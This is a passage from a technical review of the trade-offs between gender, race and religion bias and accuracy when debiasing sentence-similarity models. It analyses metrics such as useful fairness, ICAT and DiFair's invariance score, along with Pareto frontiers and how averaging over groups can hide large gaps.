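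*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends this to numerical predictions, which are closer to STS. Under parity, the average absolute errors for the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' average targets. If STS-B pairs about men had an average rating of 2.9 and pairs about women 2.5, the two errors would add up to at least 0.4 points. Zhao also points out that a minority group can lose accuracy without a visible drop in overall accuracy.

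But an identity swap compares two versions of one pair and doesn't test for parity, so it doesn't matter whether sentences about women have lower ratings in general. In Bias-STS-B, each combination of template and profession appears once with "man" and once with "woman", so even the parity bound is zero unless people rate the two versions differently.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, connect the two kinds of fairness. In their model, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity within each level of a hidden variable, such as a student's ability. The extra squared error of the best fair predictor is never more than the unfairness of the best unrestricted one. They measure unfairness by how far the predictions for different groups at the same level lie from a common distribution. For sentence pairs, $z$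 takes the place of ability and can be read directly, so it does not need to be estimated. Fairness adds no error if the best unrestricted model already treats both versions of each pair alike.

All of these results assume that the target is correct, but human ratings may contain stereotypes. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives conditions under which a counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one on unbiased data. One condition is that the bias comes only from how inputs were selected for the dataset. There are no such simple conditions when the labels contain errors. If STS-B raters shared the stereotype about nurses, a model that ignored it would have a slightly lower ρ.

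### Equally accurate models with different stereotypes

The best direct evidence on STS-B comes from the 100 versions of BERT Large in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which differ only in random seed. Their accuracy (ρ) was only weakly related to their employment correlation (r). If accuracy on STS-B required strong stereotypes, the versions with an r of 0.3 would have been clearly less accurate than those with an r of 0.7.

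The same paper repeated the experiment with pronoun resolution. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with women's employment ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.29.

The researchers also examined how the similarity scores of 20 fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model differed from their average. The largest pattern, which accounted for 22% of the variation, lined up with gender stereotypes. Models at one end scored "man" with "nurse" or "receptionist", and "woman" with "mechanic" or "carpenter", as if the words contradicted each other, while models at the other end did not. Stereotyping was therefore one of the main ways these equally trained models differed.

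Some of the variation began in pre-training. The variation in r between the five pre-trained models was 9.66 times what one would expect if the pre-training seed made no difference. A developer could therefore train several versions and keep the least stereotyped one that is accurate enough. But none of the 100 models had an r near zero, so choosing a seed can't replace debiasing. Still, the experiment shows that much of the stereotyping adds little or nothing to accuracy.

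### Narrow text and forgetting

Training a model further on a small, specialised body of text can make it forget what it learned. CDA often involves this kind of training, so a loss of accuracy might have little to do with gender. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Fatemi, Xing and colleagues, 2021) includes the control experiment that most other studies lack.

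They started with RoBERTa, a model pretrained on 160 GB of varied text. They collected 6.1 GB of Wikipedia sentences that mention professions and added gender-swapped copies. They trained one copy of the model on this text for 100,000 steps and another on the same sentences without the swapped copies. Their own method, GEEP, freezes the model and trains only a new vector for each of 303 professions. The table gives the results on STS-B, where 100 is a perfect correlation, and on CoLA, which tests how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

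| Further training | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 64.1 |
| All weights, swapped text | 88.3 | 38.9 |
| All weights, unswapped text | 89.5 | 40.2 |
| Profession vectors only, swapped text | 89.9 | 50.5 |
| Profession vectors only, unswapped text | 90.4 | 59.6 |

Training all the weights on swapped text lowered the STS-B score by 2.4 points, but training them on unswapped text produced half of that loss. On CoLA, training on unswapped text produced nearly all of the loss. Each figure is an average of five runs, so the 2.4-point drop is probably real, but differences of a few tenths could be chance.

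The other half of the STS-B loss isn't necessarily caused by making the model fairer either. Fatemi and colleagues found that their swapping sometimes produced mistakes in which the pronoun changed but the noun didn't, because rare gendered nouns such as "spinster" were not on the word list.

GEEP lost only 0.8 points on STS-B. On a pronoun test that penalises stereotypes about professions, the original RoBERTa scored 50.9%, compared with 57.3% after training all the weights and 64.5% with GEEP. GEEP therefore lost less accuracy than training all the weights and removed more bias, at least by this measure.

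BERT's STS-B score, by contrast, stayed at 88.0 after training all the weights on swapped text, but fell to 87.0 with GEEP. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that BERT forgot less because its original training text was smaller and also came from Wikipedia. They also trained it for only 10,000 steps, a tenth as many as RoBERTa, which may matter just as much. Freezing most of a model isn't always the safer choice, but the RoBERTa results show that a drop after CDA can't be attributed entirely to fairness.

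### Projections that remove more than gender

Other methods find the direction in a model's embeddings that encodes gender and remove it by projection. If that direction also encodes information the task needs, the projection removes some of that information too.

Suppose, in an invented example with two-number embeddings, that gender varies along $c = (1, 0.5)$ and the information needed for the task varies along $t = (0, 1)$. The usual orthogonal projection removes whatever part of a vector points along $c$. It turns $t$ into $(-0.4, 0.8)$, so the task information is now distorted. An oblique projection can remove $c$ at a slant instead:

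$$P(x_1, x_2) = (0,\; x_2 - 0.5\,x_1)$$

This sends $c$ to zero as well, but leaves $t$ exactly as it was.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, work out the general version. They look for the projection that changes the embeddings least while meeting two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{x,z} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{x,y} = \Sigma_{x,y}$$

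Here $z$ stands for the concept to remove, such as gender, and $y$ for the task label. $\Sigma_{x,z}$ and $\Sigma_{x,y}$ are their covariances with the embeddings. The first condition prevents a linear classifier from detecting gender, and the second preserves the linear relationship with the task.

Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear last layer is retrained afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). But the choice of projection does matter when the last layer stays fixed. Systems that compare embeddings by cosine similarity often have no last layer to retrain, so a poorly chosen projection could hurt them more than it would hurt a fine-tuned regressor.

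Their method can't prevent a loss of accuracy if the task depends on the removed direction. A similarity model needs some information about gender to tell the singing man from the singing woman. No projection can both keep and erase that information, so this part of the loss is unavoidable.

A method may also remove the wrong direction. Some methods train a classifier to detect the concept and then remove the direction it uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that such a classifier also used other features, even in a set-up designed to make that unlikely, so removing its direction removes part of those features too.

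### Two methods that claim to avoid the loss

In *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that debiasing can remove a model's gender bias without reducing its accuracy if it changes only the right part of the model. They divide the bias into two parts, one from the vectors for occupation words and one from the layers that process them. They then adjust each occupation's vector until GPT-2 is about equally likely to continue with "he" or "she", while keeping the new vector close to the old one.

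Their proof shows that the two parts can be separated, but they rely on earlier work for the claim that changing the vectors is harmless. Their results are mixed. On STS-B, their method lowered GPT-2 small's score from 84.26 to 82.77, while three other debiasing methods scored between 83.99 and 84.18. GPT-2 medium's score rose from 87.38 to 87.44, the best result of the four methods, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled from 18.5 to 36.9.

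One possible reason is that GPT-2 splits words into pieces. "Jeweler" and "entertainer" share their last piece, so changing the vector for that piece also affects every other word that contains it, which may include many words that aren't occupations.

In *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, Yang and Feng (2019) report a large gain in accuracy, which is more surprising. They used GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They predicted the vector of every other word from the vectors of 446 gendered words, and subtracted the prediction. To score a pair of sentences, they averaged the word vectors in each sentence and compared the averages. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for four years of the STS competition and for SICK, a similar dataset.

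| Test set | Original GloVe | Gender direction removed | Yang and Feng's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 48.92 | 48.03 | 51.27 |
| STS 2013 | 46.90 | 46.92 | 52.46 |
| STS 2014 | 50.99 | 50.41 | 60.07 |
| STS 2015 | 51.26 | 50.02 | 61.36 |
| SICK | 62.11 | 61.23 | 62.56 |

The average improvement was 14.71%, but it probably has little to do with gender. Yang and Liu's *Causally Denoise Word Embeddings Using Half-Sibling Regression* (2019) used the same kind of regression with 179 function words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the gendered words, and GloVe's STS results improved by 22.06% on average. Most of the function words have no connection with gender, though the list includes "he" and "she". The two papers used different GloVe vectors, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

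A simpler method in Yang and Liu's comparison removes the two strongest patterns shared by all the word vectors, without using a word list. It raised the average score for STS 2015 from 55.68 to 64.58. GloVe vectors seem to contain a lot of shared noise that interferes with measuring similarity, and a regression on almost any set of words may remove some of it. The gain from removing this noise could easily hide a small loss from removing gender.

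The middle column of the table is a better guide to that loss, because its method removes only a gender direction from words that aren't gendered by definition. The results range from a gain of 0.02 points to a loss of 1.24. Even these figures may overstate the unavoidable loss, since the direction could carry other information needed to score similarity.

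## Can one number combine fairness and accuracy?

A single number makes models easy to rank, but it can hide what has changed. Jain and colleagues proposed one for Bias-STS-B, called useful fairness. It correctly gives a very low score to a model that rates every pair the same. But a developer can raise it just by squeezing a model's scores closer together, and it can rise even when every score gap grows. It is safer to report accuracy and bias separately, with bias measured as the score gap divided by the spread of the model's scores.

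### Useful fairness

Jain and colleagues introduced useful fairness, written Ψ, because a model can get a perfect score gap of zero by rating every pair the same. For one attribute it is

$$\Psi = \rho \cdot \alpha\,(1 - \Delta)$$

With α set to 1, Ψ equals ρ(1 − Δ). Another value would not change the models' ranking, because α multiplies every result equally.

If all of a model's scores are identical, ρ is undefined (0/0). If they differ only by small random amounts, ρ and Ψ are both close to zero, so the formula works as intended in this extreme case.

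For ordinary BERT, the gaps for gender, race and religion are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.07. They average 0.113, so the average Ψ is 0.78 × (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.69. The fused model, MAFIA, has a reported Ψ of 0.77, the highest of the BERT models. Jain and colleagues did not test how Ψ changes with the scale of the scores or the weight on each part, but readers can calculate this from the published figures.

### Squeezing the scores

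As shown earlier, squeezing all of a model's scores by a factor $c$ shrinks Δ but not ρ, so

$$\Psi' = \rho\,(1 - c\,\Delta)$$

With $c = 0.1$, BERT's average gap falls from 0.113 to 0.011 and its Ψ rises to 0.77, level with the fused model's. BERT's mean score was 3.34, so the squeeze would turn scores of 4.09, 1.79 and 1.25 into about 3.42, 3.19 and 3.13. Their order doesn't change, so any bias in a ranking based on them would remain the same.

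Making $c$ small enough brings Ψ as close as we like to ρ, which is 0.78 for BERT. The same is true of every model with a positive ρ, so if developers can rescale, comparing models on Ψ amounts to comparing them on accuracy alone. Ψ penalises a model for giving identical scores, but not for giving nearly identical scores in the right order.

Models' scores can differ in scale without anyone trying to manipulate the result. According to Hugging Face's *E5-large* page, this embedding model's cosine scores fall mostly between 0.7 and 1.0 because of a training setting. The page's guidance is to look at the order of the scores, not their absolute values. Stretching that range to between 0 and 1 would multiply the score gap by 3.3 and lower Ψ without changing how the model ranks sentences.

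### Accuracy outweighs bias

Ψ is the product of ρ and 1 − Δ, so whichever varies more between models has more influence on the ranking. Across the 16 versions of BERT in Jain and colleagues' fusion experiments, the highest ρ was 91% above the lowest (0.86 versus 0.45). The highest value of 1 − Δ, using average gaps, was only 19% above the lowest (0.92 versus 0.78).

Ψ can rise even when bias gets worse, as it did for the model that fuses the gender and race adapters. Compared with ordinary BERT, its gender gap rose from 0.18 to 0.28, its race gap from 0.09 to 0.14 and its religion gap from 0.07 to 0.11. Jain and colleagues remark that this combination "worsens the bias", but Ψ still went up from 0.69 to 0.70 because ρ rose from 0.78 to 0.86. At that ρ, the average gap could have been 73% larger than BERT's before Ψ fell below BERT's.

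Raising the bias term to a power, as in ρ(1 − Δ)^β, can give bias more weight. At β = 2, BERT scores 0.61 and the gender-race model 0.58, which reverses their order at β = 1. The order changes at a β of about 1.3, and there is no obvious reason to prefer β = 1 to β = 2.

However, all three gaps grew by almost the same proportion, about 56%. This would happen if the gender-race model treated groups just as BERT does but spread its scores over a wider range. The published results don't include the spread of its scores, so we can't tell whether it is really more biased. Either way, Ψ does not separate a change in bias from a change in scale.

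### The units of the gap

The formula subtracts Δ from 1, which makes sense only if Δ can't exceed 1, but it can on a scale from 0 to 5. If two models both have a Δ of 1.5, a model with a ρ of 0.9 has a Ψ of −0.45, while one with a ρ of 0.5 has a Ψ of −0.25, so the less accurate model gets the higher score.

Jain and colleagues seem to have calculated Δ from raw scores out of 5. They don't mention dividing the scores by 5 first, and their example scores run up to 4.19. The sizes of the gaps also suggest raw scores. If BERT's gender gap of 0.18 were on a 0 to 1 scale, swapping the identity word would move the score by an average of 0.9 points out of 5, about three times the man-woman gap that Lauscher and colleagues found for BERT.

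None of the published gaps is anywhere near 1, so Ψ never becomes negative. The units still affect the ranking:

| Model | ρ | Average Δ | Ψ with scores from 0 to 5 | Ψ with scores divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.113 | 0.692 | 0.762 |
| Gender and race adapters fused | 0.86 | 0.177 | 0.708 | 0.830 |
| All four adapters fused (MAFIA) | 0.84 | 0.077 | 0.776 | 0.827 |

These values come from rounded figures, so they differ slightly from the published ones. On the original scale, MAFIA scores clearly better than the gender-race model. After division by 5, the two score nearly the same, although the gender-race model's average gap is still more than twice as large as MAFIA's.

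### StereoSet's combined score

Other bias tests combine their results differently. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, gave language models sentences such as "Our housekeeper is a ___" with three possible endings: a stereotype ("Mexican"), an anti-stereotype ("American") and a meaningless word. The language-model score, $lms$, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful ending to the meaningless one. The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The combined score, ICAT, is

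$$\text{ICAT} = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

Nadeem and colleagues chose this formula to meet three requirements. An ideal model gets 100, a model that always prefers stereotypes (or always anti-stereotypes) gets 0, and a model that chooses at random gets 50. These are some of their results:

| Model | Language-model score | Stereotype score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 |
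| BERT Base | 85.4 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 83.6 | 56.4 | 73.0 |
| Ensemble of three models | 90.5 | 62.5 | 68.0 |

RoBERTa had almost no preference for stereotypes, but it ranks below BERT on ICAT because it chose meaningless endings more often. The ensemble had the best language-model score but also ranks below BERT, because it was more stereotyped. So neither part of ICAT dominates the result, whereas accuracy dominates Ψ. ICAT also depends only on which ending the model prefers, so compressing the model's scores into a narrower range can't change it.

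Very different models can still get the same ICAT score. A score of 50 could come from random guessing, or from a model that never picks a meaningless ending but picks the stereotypical one three times out of four.

A combined score becomes a problem when a paper presents it as a measure of bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) studies models whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. It puts the fairness and language parts of ICAT on a scale from 0 to 1 and defines a "bias score" as 1 minus their product. Suppose the fairness part stays at 0.8 while the language part falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The bias score then rises from 0.28 to 0.44, although the model favours stereotypes no more than before.

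### DiFair's gender invariance score

Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, measure accuracy on gender itself. Their benchmark has 2,506 sentences with a hidden gendered word. In 984 of them the rest of the sentence shows which gender is correct, and in the other 1,522 it doesn't. For each sentence they take the model's highest probability for a male word and for a female word, and calculate the absolute difference $d$ between them. They then average over each set:

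$$\text{GSS} = \bar d_{\text{specific}}, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - \bar d_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{GIS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{GSS} \cdot \text{GNS}}{\text{GSS} + \text{GNS}}$$

GSS is high if the model clearly favours one gender when the sentence indicates one, and GNS is high if it favours neither when the sentence leaves gender open. The gender invariance score (GIS) is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either score is low. A person scored 93.9% on the task, and the best model, XLNet-large, scored 70.0%.

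The table shows what several debiasing methods did to BERT Base, in percent. The last column, the ordinary average, is added for comparison.

| Model | GSS | GNS | GIS | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| With more dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| With CDA | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 | 60.2 |
| With Lauscher and colleagues' adapter | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 | 57.3 |
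| With Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 | 52.9 |

CDA made BERT much more neutral where gender was open, but it also weakened the model's preference for the correct gender where the sentence stated it. It lowered the ordinary average by less than one point but the harmonic mean by 12. Zakizadeh and colleagues found that few debiased models beat the original on GIS. These models usually still predicted a suitable gendered word, but they gave the correct gender too little extra probability.

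GIS also handles squeezing better. If we halve all of BERT's probability differences, GNS rises to 82.0, but GSS falls to 29.0 and GIS to 42.8. Adding the singing pairs suggested earlier would protect a similarity test in the same way, because squeezing would reduce the wanted differences along with the unwanted ones.

### Dividing the gap by the spread

The simplest correction to Δ is the one suggested earlier, which divides each gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores. This needs no new test sentences, because Jain and colleagues published the variance of five models' scores on 1,000 STS-B pairs, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

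| Model | Standard deviation | Gender gap, divided | Race gap, divided | Religion gap, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gender adapter | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Race adapter | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 1.34 |
| Religion adapter | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Fused model (MAFIA) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The gender adapter halved the raw gender gap but did not shrink it relative to the spread. The race and religion adapters roughly doubled the relative gaps they were meant to reduce. The fused model still does better than BERT, but by a smaller margin. Its gender gap is 17% smaller than BERT's relative to the spread, compared with 33% smaller in raw points. The difference in the religion gap is small enough to come from rounding.

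The published variances look surprisingly small. BERT's score of 1.25 for the sentence pair about a man flying a plane and a train crash is more than four standard deviations below BERT's mean, and the fused model's score of 1.35 is more than six below its own mean. If all the variances are too small by the same factor, the comparison between models still holds.

Dividing by the spread doesn't correct for a model that bunches its scores together only in the part of the scale where Bias-STS-B pairs fall and spreads them out elsewhere. Researchers could check for this by converting each score to its percentile among the model's STS-B scores and measuring how many percentiles a swap moves it.

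### Showing both results

Plotting accuracy against bias avoids choosing a weight. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Of the 16 BERT versions in Jain and colleagues' fusion experiments, only three are on the frontier for ρ and average Δ:

- all four adapters, with a ρ of 0.84 and an average gap of 0.08
- gender, race and religion, with 0.85 and 0.12
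- gender and race, with 0.86 and 0.18

On this frontier, the choice is fairly easy, because moving from the four-adapter model to the gender-race model gains only 0.02 in ρ and more than doubles the average gap. That gain is also uncertain. If the researchers used the 1,379 STS-B test pairs, the 95% interval for a ρ of 0.84 is about 0.82 to 0.85, before counting variation between training runs. But the frontier uses raw gaps, so compressing BERT's scores to a tenth of their range would put BERT on it. The bias axis should therefore show the gap divided by the spread of the model's scores.

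Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show how much can depend on the way researchers pick one model to represent each method. They compared four debiasing methods on a task that predicts people's professions from their biographies. For each method they chose a model by seven different rules, such as the highest accuracy or the best fairness within a 5-point loss of accuracy. They then measured how far it was from a perfect result:

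$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(1 - \text{accuracy})^2 + (1 - \text{fairness})^2}$$

Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule. To avoid picking a model, Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under a method's whole trade-off curve, or under only the part a user would accept. The area is still one number, but it summarises every setting of a method. A method called DADV scored slightly higher than A-ADV on this measure, although the two curves cross and A-ADV is better over part of the range.

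*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) points out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three models have accuracy and fairness of (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.65, 0.65). None of them is worse than another on both measures. But for any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two models has a weighted sum of 0.7 or more, so the balanced model, at 0.65, never has the highest sum.

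A frontier also depends on the metrics used for its axes. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) reports an example from predicting how long patients survive. Six settings were on the frontier when the researchers measured accuracy by the C-index, which checks only whether the model ranks patients correctly. Only one remained when they used the integrated Brier score, which also checks the predicted probabilities. Pearson correlation similarly misses part of the error in STS scores. Mean squared error against the human ratings would detect a squeezed model, because its scores would be too close together to match the ratings.

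Evaluators need to check the actual outputs even when a Pareto frontier looks good. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) found that one debiasing method for image generators beat almost every alternative on both fairness and utility, but warned that the numbers alone could be misleading.

### Setting a minimum accuracy

A developer who has to choose one model can set a minimum ρ and take the least biased model above it. With a minimum of 0.80, the four-adapter model has the smallest average gap. With a minimum of 0.85, the model that fuses gender, race and religion does. The developer chooses the minimum to suit the application, and others can see that choice and disagree with it.

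The minimum should come from a well-trained baseline. BERT Base normally reaches about 0.89 on STS-B, so a minimum of 0.78, the score of Jain and colleagues' baseline, would be too low. The minimum should also allow for chance. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) estimates the smallest possible fairness violation at every level of accuracy, with confidence intervals around the whole curve. A model whose bias is well above the interval for its level of accuracy could probably be made fairer without losing accuracy.

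### Adjustable debiasing

Most debiasing methods produce one model per training run, so drawing a trade-off curve takes many runs. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, built a module called ConGater whose strength users can change after training. It multiplies each value in a layer's output by a gate between 0 and 1. If $x$ is the number the module calculates for that value and $\omega$ is the chosen strength, the gate is

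$$g_\omega(x) = 1 - \frac{\log_2(\omega + 1)}{1 + e^x}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

At $\omega = 0$, every gate is 1 and the original model is unchanged. At $\omega = 1$, the gates have their full effect. The module trains only at $\omega = 1$, and intermediate values need no further training.

Masoudian and colleagues tested it on a search task with 215 queries and 8.8 million passages. They measured accuracy by how high the first relevant result ranked, and fairness by how gender-neutral the top ten results were. The best possible score on each measure is 1.

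| Model | Search accuracy | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Whole model retrained, strongest debiasing | 0.079 | 0.972 |

At full strength, ConGater was about twice as accurate as the retrained model at almost the same neutrality. Accuracy fell faster as the strength increased. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.8 lowered accuracy by 11%, and raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowered it by a further 19%. A developer who saw only the result at full strength would not know that more than half of the gain in neutrality was possible with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

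The right strength may also vary between queries. Someone who searches for "how to become CEO?" should probably get neutral results, but gender is relevant to a search for early symptoms of pregnancy. But users can also turn an adjustable setting off, which Masoudian and colleagues warn against in job recommendation.

For similarity scores there may be an even simpler control. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* proves that, in its setting, the best predictor under a limit on unfairness is a mixture of the best unrestricted predictor $f^*$ and the best fair one $f_0^*$:

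$$f_\alpha = \sqrt{\alpha}\, f^* + (1 - \sqrt{\alpha})\, f_0^*$$

Here α runs from 0 (fully fair) to 1 (unrestricted). If the fair score for a Bias-STS-B pair is the average of the "man" and "woman" scores, as suggested earlier, setting α to 0.25 would halve the gap between those two scores. Unlike squeezing, this would leave the model's scores for all other pairs unchanged.

### When a single number is useful

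A program that has to choose between options automatically needs a single number. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one such case, in which a judge model rates each word that could fill a gap for fairness and fluency, both from 0 to 1. The program then looks for the word with the highest combined score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{fairness} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{fluency}$$

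This avoids some of the problems with Ψ because the two ratings have fixed scales and the weight is explicit. An automatic search for training settings could also use a combined score, as long as the spread of the similarity scores stays roughly constant or the formula corrects for it.

The weight can still decide the result. If we apply this formula to the DiFair figures, with GNS as fairness and GSS in place of fluency, ordinary BERT scores higher than the CDA version at α = 0.50 but lower at α = 0.53. Developers should set the weight before they see the results, and check whether a slightly different weight would have changed their choice of model.

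## What do averages over groups and attributes hide?

An average gap can stay the same while a model becomes fairer on one attribute and less fair on another. It can also be small even when a model treats one group very differently from the rest. Bias-STS-B results are averaged over attributes, groups, professions and sentences, so a low average doesn't rule out a large bias in one of them. The largest gap shows such biases better, but noise inflates it more than the average. The test has no sentences about combined identities such as Black women, so no summary of its results can show how a model treats them.

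### Three models with the same average

These are the score gaps that Jain and colleagues published for ordinary BERT and for two of their debiased versions:

| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.113 |
| BERT with the race adapter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.113 |
| BERT with the religion adapter | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.113 |

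The race adapter halved the gender gap and reduced the race gap by a third, but it nearly tripled the religion gap. Jain and colleagues point to the smaller gender gap as a side effect of debiasing for race, but the rise in the religion gap is a larger one. The religion adapter changed no gap by more than 0.01. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that all three models were equally biased and that debiasing had no effect.

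The word lists may explain part of this. Some of the 156 pairs in the race list swap religions, not races. The list pairs "Christian", "Hindu", "Jew" and "Sikh" each with "Muslim" and leaves out Buddhists. Training on these swaps could have changed how the model treats some religions and not others. Jain and colleagues could check this by removing the religious pairs and retraining the race adapter.

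The three averages are also equal only when measured in raw points. Dividing each gap by the spread of the model's scores, as suggested earlier, gives averages of 0.24 for BERT, 0.57 for the religion adapter and 0.80 for the race adapter.

### A gender gap that quadrupled

Jain and colleagues also applied MAFIA to XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa:

| Model | ρ | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Average gap | Useful fairness |
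|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| XLM-R with MAFIA | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The gender gap more than quadrupled, while the race and religion gaps fell. The average gap rose by about 70%, a much weaker warning sign than the gender gap. Useful fairness tripled because ρ rose so much.

Jain and colleagues suggest that XLM-R was already fairly neutral on gender because its training text was much larger, and that the gender adapter narrowed the model to Wikipedia. XLM-R did start out neutral on StereoSet, favoring the gender stereotype in 50.36% of cases, against an ideal of 50%. With the gender adapter alone, the figure was 50.27%, so the adapter did no visible harm on that test. If it caused the problem, it did so only after fusion or only for similarity scores.

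Another possible reason is that ordinary XLM-R had hardly learned the task. A model with a ρ of 0.20 may give most pairs similar scores, which keeps every gap small. Learning the task would then spread out the scores and widen the gaps. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the race and religion gaps shrank.

The way MAFIA trains its fusion layer makes such surprises more likely. The layer learns only from the STS-B ratings, so nothing at that stage penalises a growing gap. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, trained theirs differently. They fused separate debiasing adapters, including one for gender and one for age in a test on tweets, and minimised

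$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{bias},\,i}$$

with one bias term for each attribute. This sum can still trade one attribute against another, but it does penalise bias on each of them during fusion.

### One group among many

Averaging over groups causes a similar problem within a single attribute. Suppose a test puts $k$ groups into otherwise identical sentences, and a model scores one group $g$ points away from all the others, which it scores alike. There are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons between groups, and only the $k-1$ that involve the odd group show a difference. The score gap is therefore

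$$\Delta = \frac{(k-1)\,g}{k(k-1)/2} = \frac{2g}{k}$$

The largest possible gap also depends on $k$. It occurs when half the groups, or as close to half as possible, score 0 and the rest score 5.

| Number of groups | Gap if one group differs by $g$ | Largest possible gap on a scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (man and woman) | $g$ | 5.00 |
| 7 (gender) | 0.29$g$ | 2.86 |
| 10 (race) | 0.20$g$ | 2.78 |
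| 11 (religion) | 0.18$g$ | 2.73 |

A model that scored Hindus one point below each of ten other religious groups would have a religion gap of 0.18. BERT's published gender gap is also 0.18, but it may come from a different pattern.

Gaps for different attributes are therefore not on the same scale. If a single outlying group caused each of BERT's gaps, that group would score 0.63 points away from the others for gender, 0.45 for race and 0.39 for religion. The underlying difference for gender would then be only 1.6 times that for religion, although the gender gap is 2.6 times the religion gap. If the groups instead split evenly into two sets with different scores, the number of groups would hardly affect the gap beyond seven groups. Jain and colleagues don't give scores for individual groups, so we can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth. A model could even score "man" and "woman"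 identically and still have BERT's gender gap.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted the measures by what they compare. A pairwise comparison, such as Δ, gives the typical difference between two groups. A background comparison sets each group against a reference, such as all the groups together or the sentence before any swap. Other measures use all the groups' scores at once, for example by subtracting the lowest from the highest.

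They argue that a measure should not depend on how many groups a test includes. Two influential measures add up the differences, so they grow as researchers add groups. A third compares every pair of groups but divides by the number of groups, so with eleven groups the result is five times too large. Δ divides by the number of pairs, which prevents this error.

Averaging over groups can dilute a large gap between them even when the division is correct. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a model that finds place names in text, and sorted countries into six groups by economic output. They found a big gap in performance between the richest countries and those with lower output, but measures that averaged over the groups diluted it. They recommend reporting results for each group whenever possible.

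Comparing each group with a background reference would help on Bias-STS-B. If the reference is the average of all the groups, the odd group differs from it by 0.86$g$ with seven groups and 0.91$g$ with eleven. But this helps only if researchers report each group separately, because averaging the seven absolute differences reduces the result to 0.24$g$, slightly lower than Δ.

A two-group test can also miss the affected group. One of Czarnowska and colleagues' sentiment models showed no detectable difference between male and female names (p = 0.87), but the differences were highly significant when the test compared eight explicitly named gender groups (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). The model treated the "cis" group most differently, and a comparison of men and women would not have included that group.

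### Extreme sentences

Δ also averages over 60 professions and roughly 283 templates. Suppose a model scores men and women alike for 57 professions but one point apart for the other three. Its score gap would be 0.05, less than half the 0.121 that Lauscher and colleagues measured for their debiased BERT. A recruiter using the model to fill one of those three jobs would still get the one-point difference.

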